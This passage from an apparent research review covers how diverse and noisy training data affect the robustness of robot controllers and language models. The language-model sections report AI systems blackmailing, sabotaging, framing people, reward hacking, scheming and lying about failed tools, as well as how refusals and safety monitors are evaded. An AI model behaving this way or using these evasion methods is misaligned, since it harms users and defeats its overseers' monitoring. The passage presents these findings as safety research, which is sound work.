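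On 480 real webcam pictures, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated ones. A robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. With 10,000 training pictures, the error rose sharply when the pictures shared fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. Training on 10,000 pictures that shared 1,000 sets worked about as well as training on 1,000 pictures that each had their own, so new textures helped more than new arrangements of the objects.

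Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time (average error on real pictures, in centimetres):

| Training pictures | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Adding noise to the training images made almost no difference. Training without other objects in the scene quadrupled the error when real scenes contained them, even with random textures and lighting.

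### Ranges that widen as the controller succeeds

Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice for a five-fingered hand at OpenAI. In automatic domain randomisation, each setting has a lower and an upper limit, and both start at a value measured on the real robot. The program then repeats these steps:

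1. Draw every setting at random from its current range.
2. Pick one setting and one of its limits at random, and put the setting exactly at that limit.
3. Run the controller and record how many goals it reaches.
4. After enough results for that limit, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the limit inwards.

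Between these tests, the controller trains on settings drawn from the full current ranges, so the simulation gets harder only as fast as the controller improves.

The clearest evidence comes from a simpler task, turning a block to one target position after another. Two controllers trained for the same time and differed only in their randomisation ranges. In simulation, the controller with manually chosen ranges reached 42.5 targets in a row on average, and the one with automatic ranges reached 40.5. On the real robot hand, the manual version reached 2.7 and the automatic version 13.3. Manually tuned ranges also went out of date. An earlier controller had reached 18.8 targets on the real hand, but reached only 4.0 when the team ran it again after changing the hardware.

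For the cube, ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to carry out the moves. The team gave the hand a solved cube and a fixed scramble to perform, which is as difficult as solving it. The full scramble takes 43 moves, including 26 quarter turns of a face. The first half takes 22 moves, including 15 quarter turns. Each controller had ten attempts:

| Training | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
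|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same controller, using cameras alone | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. The long run also used more computing power, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of wider ranges.

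The team then tested the best controller with disturbances that were not in its training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves under each condition, but the team did not measure how often it failed.

They did measure the effects of disturbances in simulation. Over 10,000 trials, the controller, which has a memory, took about 1.6 seconds longer on its first flip of the cube than on later flips, which took about 4 seconds. Erasing the memory partway through a trial brought back some of the delay. The controller evidently uses its first moves to learn how a particular hand and cube behave, so it doesn't have to handle every hand and cube the same way.

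### More places, more objects or more demonstrations

Robots can also learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing a task. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied what to record, mainly using the tasks of pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded about 110 usable demonstrations in each of 32 places, with different objects in each, and trained controllers on subsets of them. They tested each controller 40 times across eight new places with new objects and scored it from 0 to 1.

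These controllers all learned from about 450 demonstrations:

| Places, each with its own objects | Demonstrations per place | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading the same effort over more places helped a lot, but doubling the demonstrations in each of eight places to 110 did not help (0.63 and 0.56).

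Lin and colleagues also varied places and objects separately. After training with eight objects in one place, controllers scored about 0.8 on new objects there. After training with one object in eight places, they scored 0.69 for pouring and 0.60 for the mouse task in new places. New places were harder than new objects, at least with this little variety.

The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of N, the number of places with their own objects:

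1 − score ≈ 1.07 N^(−0.58) for pouring, and 1.26 N^(−0.68) for the mouse

Doubling N therefore removes a little over a third of the shortfall. By this formula, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, but this extrapolates far beyond the six data points, which go up to only 32 places.

Lin and colleagues recommend recording in as many places as possible, with one new object and about 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, for which four people collected the data in an afternoon. Success rates in new places were 85% for pouring, 92.5% for the mouse, 87.5% for towels and 90% for chargers. In the worst of the eight places, the rates were 40%, 80%, 60% and 60%, each from only five attempts.

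Thirty-two places were enough partly because the controllers started from an image network already trained on a large collection of pictures. Pouring scores were 0.90 with this pretrained network and 0.03 with the same network trained from scratch.

### Robot results from 2025 and 2026

Later robots were trained on much broader data. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes absent from its training, consistently completing tasks such as putting dishes in the sink. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares a small controller with π0, a model pretrained on broad robot data. When the dishes to be cleared were new, the small controller's success rate fell from 86% to about 12%, while π0's fell only from 85% to 81%. Data from sources other than robots can also help. *GR-3 Technical Report*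 (2025) describes a model trained on pictures with text as well as robot recordings. It succeeded with unfamiliar objects 57.8% of the time, compared with 40% for π0, and did substantially better than a version trained on robot recordings alone.

Some variety is harmful. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that adding new kinds of task helped more than adding demonstrations of each task. It also found that differences between the people giving the demonstrations could harm training, because they worked at different speeds. A robot that copies both a fast and a slow person gets conflicting examples of what to do next. Lin and colleagues had similarly advised people collecting demonstrations to agree on how to do the task and how long it should take.

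Jin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots to test which variations matter for current models that learn only in simulation. Varying the height of the table and the position of the camera helped more than varying textures or lighting. Work in 2017 emphasised textures, but the task was different. Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height and trained the network only to locate an object, whereas the newer models must also turn camera images into movements. Jin and colleagues also found that changing the scene at every simulated step worked better than changing it once per attempt, and that more realistic graphics and physics helped up to a point.

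### Driving under changed conditions

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained networks to drive a simulated car and then changed the setting, season, weather, time of day or type of other road user. They ran 100 episodes per condition, each at most about seven seconds long. The table gives success in per cent for a network that used features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained image model. It trained first on country roads by day, then also on country roads at night, and finally on city streets by day as well, always in dry summer weather:

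| Test condition | One training condition | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, summer, day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| City, summer, day | 60.6 | 70.1 | (in training) |
| City, summer, day, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Country, winter, day, snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Country, summer, night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |

Adding night drives in the country to the training data raised the success rate in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%. Adding city drives then greatly improved success in the city in rain, but success on snowy country roads ended at 94.1%, compared with 99.1% for the network trained on one condition. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that a network of limited size has to compromise when it fits several conditions. With 100 episodes, the standard error can be nearly 5 points for rates of 60 or 70% and over 2 points for 94.1%, so neither the rise in the city by day nor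 the drop on snowy roads is certain.

They also report that going from 5 to 14 recorded drives raised average success in unseen conditions by 11.8 points, but the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets were recorded in summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Pretrained features helped much more. With the same 14 drives, BLIP-2 features raised average success to 88.5%, but the network then needed over two seconds per picture, far too long for driving. CLIP features gave 86.4% in about a thirty-fifth of the time.

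Tests of single changes did not predict the effect of combinations. Across the networks, moving from country to city and moving from day to night each lowered success by about 31% on average. Making both changes lowered it by 29%, perhaps because street lights help at night. But together, moving from spring to summer and from day to night lowered it by 81%.

### Ranges that are too wide

Too much variation can make a controller cautious. Suppose a controller corrects an error of 1 with a push of strength k, which leaves an error of 1 − bk. The number b depends on the robot's weight and friction and averages 1. If b is always 1, the best push is k = 1, which removes the whole error. If b has variance v, the smallest average squared error comes from

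k = 1/(1 + v)

If b is spread evenly between 0 and 2, v is ⅓ and k is 0.75, so the controller leaves a quarter of the error on a robot with b = 1. A controller with memory could avoid this by measuring the effect of its first push and using it to calculate b.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to measure the real robot as accurately as practical and to randomise only what remains uncertain.

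Modest variation can improve robustness by more than it reduces training performance. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated drone balancing a pole. Varying the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% lowered its score during training from 428 to 398, but raised its score in randomised tests from 440 to 643.

When Akkaya and colleagues kept the randomisation ranges fixed from the start, controllers took longer to learn with wider ranges. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a controller would succeed too rarely to learn anything.

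### Conditions nobody varied, and failures nobody saw

Engineers can randomise only the settings a simulator has. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk. They point out that many simulators have simplified motors and don't let the user change how soft a contact is during training. If the real robot differs from the simulation in one of these ways, randomising the available settings won't cover the difference. They instead add forces to the joints. A small neural network with new random weights in each episode generates these forces, so they depend on the robot's movements in ways the simulator's settings couldn't produce. The humanoid trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions, both in simulation and in reality. The method widens the range of disturbances,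 but only to those that act like forces on the joints, which excludes problems such as a dirty camera.

Real tests are slow, so most success rates come from few attempts. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models on real robots in over 800 episodes of 90 seconds, which took more than 20 hours, but each model still had only one attempt at each variant of a task. The 38 successes in 40 attempts from 2017 give a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 99% for the true success rate. For the cube hand's two successes in ten attempts at a full scramble, the interval is about 3% to 56%.

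Measuring rare failures takes far more attempts. Even 40 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 7%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 75 hours at 90 seconds each. The result would apply only to the mix of conditions in those attempts.

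## Noise and diverse safety examples in language models

Engineers can also add noise or variety to the training data of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Training on noisy text has made these models slightly better at handling spelling mistakes, but random noise seems to do little to protect them against deliberate attacks. Training on varied safety examples sometimes helps with kinds of misbehaviour that were not in the training data, but in the most careful test so far, variety itself made a clear difference for only two of seven kinds.

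### What counts as noise in text

Text has no natural equivalent of the limit ε on changes to an image. A word can't change by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the old answer is still correct. Changing one letter turns "do not delete the file" into "do now delete the file", while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

Researchers mostly add noise to text through edits that people might make themselves. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) tests swapped letters combined with deleted words, synonyms, and full paraphrases. Researchers can also add noise to the numbers a model uses to represent text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding or word vector. These numbers can change by any amount, so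 Gaussian noise and similar methods work on them much as they do on pixels.

### Random numbers added to word vectors

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise to word vectors during instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. For a text of L tokens with d numbers each, the program does the following at each training step:

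1. Look up the L × d numbers for the text.
2. Draw a random number between −1 and 1 for each of them.
3. Multiply the random numbers by α/√(Ld), add them to the word vectors, and train as usual on the original answer.

Most of the experiments set the constant α to 5, 10 or 15. With α = 5, L = 100 and d = 4,096, the noise changes each number by at most 0.008. The L2 norm of the total noise is about α/√3, or 2.9 for α = 5, however long the text is.

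GPT-4 scored the models by comparing their answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. A LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters won 29.8% of these comparisons after ordinary tuning on one popular dataset, and 64.7% after tuning with noise. Noise raised the average win rate over four datasets from 57.7% to 72.8%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

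Part of the gain may come from length, since judges tend to prefer longer answers. Noise nearly tripled the average answer length on the first dataset, from 375 to 1,062 characters. But length doesn't explain all of the gain. An older LLaMA model won 32% of comparisons after ordinary tuning and 39% when forced to write answers as long as the noise-trained model's. It won 48% when asked for long and comprehensive answers, and 62% when trained with noise. Jain and colleagues think noise keeps the model from copying the style and wording of a small dataset. Consistent with this, the noise-trained model fit its training answers less closely and predicted answers from another dataset slightly better.

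None of these results concerns worst-case behaviour. The noise was also too weak to imitate a typing error. In a sample of 5,200 training texts, it never moved a word vector closer to another token than to its own. Jain and colleagues compared random noise with noise chosen to raise the model's loss, and random noise gave better answers, with a win rate of 67.5% against 63.5%. The win rate without noise was 62.3%. However, they measured the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, not resistance to attack. They say that they did not rigorously evaluate safety, and that further tuning of a chat model might have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output.

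### Training on misspelt and scrambled instructions

Typing errors still reduce the accuracy of language models. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected more than 40,000 real typos from Wikipedia's edit history and found that they harmed every model tested across six languages. A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests, and the most accurate model on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor did. Lowercasing all the text in that study did no measurable harm. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy overall but left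 the loss from typos almost unchanged.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tried training on the errors. They took 122,806 instructions with answers and damaged the instructions in six ways, such as deleting a quarter of the words, shuffling a quarter of them, or misspelling a quarter. The table gives accuracy in per cent when every test instruction is damaged in the same ways:

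| | No instruction tuning | Clean instructions | Damaged instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, knowledge questions | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge questions | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 72B, knowledge questions | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Llama 70B, knowledge questions | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 72B, reasoning | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
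| Llama 70B, reasoning | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Most gains from tuning on damaged instructions are below one point. The largest gain, for the small Qwen model on reasoning, only made up for most of what the model had lost when tuned on clean instructions. Results on a third test, of school mathematics, are hard to interpret because accuracy was lowest when only a quarter of the instructions were damaged and rose as more were damaged.

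Training on damaged instructions did surprisingly little harm. On clean tests, a Llama model tuned on instructions with all their words shuffled did about as well as one tuned on the originals, or slightly better. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the model can often infer the task from the material accompanying the instruction. It can't always do so at test time, and a model trained on damaged instructions still answered wrongly when the test instruction had lost a key word.

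Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) report larger apparent gains in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned six small code-writing models on programming tasks described in clean or altered English, and measured how often a model's first program passed all its tests. On altered descriptions, the untuned models lost 78% of their success rate on average. The loss was 12.8% after tuning on clean descriptions and 8.2% after tuning on altered ones.

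Tuning on altered text looks less beneficial when measured by success rate. On altered descriptions, the untuned models succeeded 6.2% of the time, the models tuned on clean text 26.3%, and those tuned on altered text 26.8%, so tuning on clean text was enough to produce almost all of the improvement. The relative loss shrank partly because tuning on altered text lowered success on clean descriptions from 30.9% to 29.9%.

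The same effect appears when the kinds of noise differ between training and testing. These are success rates in per cent for one of the smaller models:

| Test descriptions | Tuned on clean text | Typing errors | Word changes | Sentence changes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Typing errors | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
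| Sentence changes | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

The model tuned on word changes lost 3.5% of its success rate when the test descriptions had word changes, compared with 13.6% for the model tuned on clean text. But the model tuned on word changes solved fewer of those problems. Its relative loss was small largely because its success rate on clean descriptions had fallen from 21.3% to 17.1%. Tuning on the mixture of all three kinds gave the best or second-best result on every altered test, much as mixtures of alterations do for images. One percentage point is fewer than two of the 161 problems, so the smaller differences mean little.

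### Answering several altered copies of a prompt

Randomised smoothing makes an image classifier more stable by voting over noisy copies of a picture. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for chatbots. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. It checks which answers comply with the request and which refuse it, and returns one that agrees with the majority. The method relies on some attacks failing when a few of their characters change, while an ordinary question usually stays readable.

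Taking a majority vote over altered copies of a request makes the model's more likely response even more likely. If the model refuses each altered copy of a harmful request with probability 80%, independently, a majority of nine copies will refuse 98% of the time. If it refuses each copy with probability 40%, the majority will refuse only 27% of the time, so voting makes refusal less likely. An attack written in ordinary sentences may survive small spelling changes and keep the probability of refusing each copy below 50%. Changing more characters might disrupt the attack, but would also garble more legitimate questions. The theorem that gives smoothed image classifiers a certified radius assumes Gaussian noise, so it doesn't apply directly to changed characters.

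Asking the model to repair the prompt first may work better than voting when errors are accidental. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compared many defences on classification tasks with altered instructions, and this kind of self-correction worked best on average. According to the summary by Alajrami and colleagues, repeated self-correction also beat ensembling, which combines several predictions. A smoothing method based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, reduced accuracy.

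### Adversarial training of language models

As with images, training on random changes differs from training on changes that someone has searched for. The search is harder in text because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and tokens are discrete, so a program can't move smoothly from one string to the next.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how this kind of training depends on the size of the model. Most of their models were classifiers that make a yes-or-no judgement, for example whether an email is spam. The attacks add a short string to a text without changing the correct answer. Attack success is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. One round of adversarial training goes as follows:

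1. Attack a random sample of training texts, using the current model, and add 200 successful or unsuccessful results to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the clean training texts.
3. Train the model on them, and save a copy for testing.

On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most adversarial training on images.

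Larger models were not reliably more robust. Without adversarial training, attacks on film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another despite being more than 50 times as large. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total.

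Howe and colleagues also trained models on random strings, the closest method here to ordinary noise training. This reduced a strong attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. Training on the strong attack protected models of every size against a weaker attack that works differently.

Protection also depended on where the attacker put the added string. After training with the string at the end of the input, large models kept most of their protection when the attacker put it nine-tenths of the way through, but small models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning. Varying the position in training would be an obvious response, though an attacker could then look for some other way to depart from the training examples.

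Finally, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. For a model of fixed size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If it raised the attacker's computation by 40%, for instance, a defender would need about four times as much training to keep up with an attacker who doubled theirs. Larger models were more favourable to the defender, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if this trend continues. That extrapolates well beyond the models they tested, which had at most about 14 billion parameters. More efficient training methods, such as ones that search for harmful changes to a model's internal values instead of its input text, could also change the balance.

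### Whether refusals carry over to new wordings and languages

Developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests with suitable refusals. The examples can't include every wording, so the model has to generalise, and it sometimes relies on a spurious feature such as a single word, much as an image classifier can rely on the background in a bird picture. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this with 256 harmful requests and five words, including "kill" and "steal". When the training answers contained a statement of refusal only for requests with one of these words, the model became less willing to answer harmless questions with that word, and its response to other questions hardly changed.

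In a related result, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refused harmless phrases that resembled harmful training requests, and refused them less often as researchers reworded them to be less similar. Both studies suggest that refusals depend partly on wording, but they measured unnecessary refusals, so they are only indirect evidence that rewording a harmful request would get past a model.

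*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents a set of refusal examples in 12 European languages. Training only in English was not enough to make models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on a multilingual knowledge test.

Not every added language may help, though. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal values that separates requests it refuses from those it answers, and strengthening that direction makes the model refuse more. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) took these directions from several languages and applied them to others. Directions from languages where the model was already fairly safe worked broadly, but those from languages where it was very unsafe didn't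 work reliably in any language.

### Chat training and agent tasks

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or changing files. A model may refuse a request in chat but still carry it out when given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they acted unsafely with tools on up to 66% of the requests they refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model chose an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five models, so a weak signal isn't the whole explanation.

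In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), about a third of harmful tool calls came with a refusal in the same turn. Training on written refusals alone, with no tool calls in the data, reduced harmful calls by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models. This suggests that chat training can carry over to tool use, but the same training gave no clear result in other models, and each result comes from a single training run.

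Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has found similar gaps in its own training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) reports that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by cheating, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved in agent tasks. More varied safety training was one of three remedies that worked. The other two were preventing the cheating and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which kept it from leading to other misbehaviour.

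Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked more closely at which safety examples help. Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 had sometimes done such things, and they attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets, measured in tokens:

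| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with the model also giving ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are ordinary chats in which a person, not the model, faces the dilemma. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the answers, as well as on the examples being different from the test. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, close to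 that of the untrained model.

Another experiment changed variety more directly. It added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools to chat exercises with harmful requests, while keeping the users' messages the same. The tools were of no use for the requests. Behaviour in the agent tests improved faster with these additions, by a small but significant margin. Anthropic has also proposed training models on varied documents that explain its principles before training them on the usual examples of good behaviour, because those examples alone fit many different rules for how to act in new situations.

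### A controlled test of diverse safety examples

Studies of commercial models can't easily show whether variety helps with unfamiliar failures, because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on a deliberately limited dataset. The classifiers read conversations and flag unsafe ones, as many companies' safety systems do. The benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 labelled conversations for training and seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out. An automated check of the training data flagged few examples of these failures, and most of those were false positives.

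Each classifier gives a conversation a score, and Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A classifier built on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data. It caught these shares of the new kinds:

| Kind of failure | Caught (%) |
|---|---|
| Manipulating the user into harmful choices | 82.7 |
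| Extreme flattery | 49.9 |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 46.3 |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1 |
| Using tools secretly | 2.8 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8%, but that includes the familiar kind, and the average over the seven new kinds is 31.3%. One reason for the low scores is that tool calls in the training data always succeed and are labeled "safe". The classifier apparently learned to treat conversations with tool calls as safe, and so failed to flag an assistant that got an error message but told the user that everything had worked.

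To see whether more varied training would help, the researchers added some of the seven kinds to the training set and tested on the others. Some kinds resemble each other, which makes the results harder to interpret. For example, adding one kind of deception about tools raised the detection rate for the other from 0.6% to 28.4%, but this may only mean that the two are alike.

They therefore compared two ways of using the same examples. To detect scheming, for example, they trained six classifiers, each on the original data and one of the other six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They also trained a single classifier on the original data and all six kinds together. Neither approach used examples of scheming.

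Suppose 40% of scheming conversations resemble disguised requests and another 20% resemble flattery. Separate classifiers trained on those two kinds would catch 60% between them. A single classifier trained on both might also catch 60% without having learned anything more general. The pooled result thus shows roughly how much similarity to individual kinds can explain. If the single classifier catches much more, it has probably learned something from the combination that no one kind could teach it. These are the results for the same Gemma model, in per cent:

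| Kind left out of training | No added kinds | Six classifiers, pooled | One classifier, six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Secret tool use | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Lying about tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Manipulation | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Disguised requests | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |

Diversity clearly helped with scheming and secret tool use. On the other five kinds, the single classifier did about as well as the pool or somewhat worse, and both usually beat the classifier with no added kinds. Much of the apparent benefit of varied training therefore comes from including examples similar to the test, as with CLIP and drawings.

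The comparison slightly favors the six separate classifiers over the single classifier trained on diverse data. Each separate classifier is allowed to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single classifier is allowed to flag only 1%. This makes the single classifier's gain on scheming more convincing, and it means that a tie doesn't prove diversity was useless. However, the single classifier also trained on more added examples than any of the separate ones, so its gains could come partly from the amount of data.

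Feng and colleagues repeated the test with five other models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The single classifier beat the pool on scheming in all six models, by 5 to 34 points, and on secret tool use in four. It did worse than the pool on manipulation in all six, and in two Gemma models it caught fewer cases of manipulation than a classifier with no added kinds. Nobody has explained why the single classifier is so consistently better on scheming. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse training data alone to catch unforeseen failures.

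### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

They propose also flagging conversations that look unlike the training data, whether or not they look unsafe. One of their methods measures how far the model's internal values for a new conversation are from those for safe training conversations, accounting for how the safe values are spread. Another measures how unexpected the words are. Combining both with the safety classifier raised the average over the seven new kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. In a different family of models, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters and both measures did slightly better than one with 32 billion parameters and neither measure. But the combined system caught less than 3% of cases in each of the two tool categories and in insecure code.

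Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless, so this approach can raise many false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, while the classifier with the distance measure flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used for the distance measure cut the flagged share to 7.6%, without reducing the share of unsafe conversations caught.

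## How much diversity is enough, and how rules and standards ask for it

Nobody has found an amount of diversity that is enough in general. Several measures quantify how varied a dataset is, but none can show on its own how a model will perform under new conditions. Rules and standards mostly require "representative" data without giving a figure, and leave developers to justify what they collected.

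### Counting sources and conditions

The simplest measure is the number of domains, such as the 323 cameras in the WILDS wildlife set. It ignores how the data divide among them. Suppose ten hospitals contribute to a dataset, but one supplies 91% of the pictures and the other nine supply 1% each. If pᵢ is the share from hospital i, the effective number of hospitals is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

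exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This is 10 when all ten hospitals contribute equally, but only 1.65 here. The measure still treats any two hospitals as equally different, even if they use the same scanner and serve the same town.

Engineers can also list the conditions in which a system should work, called its operational design domain, and check which combinations the data include. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, six types of road and three levels of traffic make 360 combinations. Six recordings could include each condition at least once, but covering every pair, such as snow at night, takes at least 30. Pairs can matter a lot. In driving tests by Mallak and Maalouf, the effects of single changes did not predict the effect of changing season and time of day together.

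Coverage does not measure variation within a category ("snow" might mean a few flakes or a blizzard) or conditions missing from the list. Finer categories capture more of this variation, but ten levels for each of the four conditions would make 10,000 combinations. Coverage also depends on where the engineer sets the boundaries between categories.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the effective number to items that are partly alike. The user chooses a similarity function k, which gives 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common. For n items, the similarities form an n × n matrix K. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and sum to 1, the score is

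exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 ln 0 as 0

Take three pictures that have nothing in common. K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the eigenvalues of K/3 are ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. The entropy is ln 3 and the score is 3. Now replace the second picture with a copy of the first:

K = [1 1 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 1]

The eigenvalues of K/3 become ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The entropy is −⅔ ln ⅔ − ⅓ ln ⅓ = 0.637, and the score is 1.89, slightly below 2 because the two distinct pictures are not equally common. If the first two pictures had a similarity of 0.5 instead, the score would be 2.75.

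The score needs no labels or reference dataset, and it can detect correlations between features. Suppose a set of bird pictures has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and the similarity of two pictures is half a point for the same type of bird plus half a point for the same background. If all four combinations are equally common, the score is 2.83. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, the score falls to 2.21. But it falls only because the similarity function compares both features. A function that ignored backgrounds would give a score of 2 in both cases, and someone who didn't suspect the background would have no reason to include it.

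A high score can also come from useless variety, since pictures of pure static may all differ from one another. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the score together with a measure of quality. The score also does not compare the data with the conditions of use, unlike the minimal sample distance, which measures how close training alterations come to a particular corruption.

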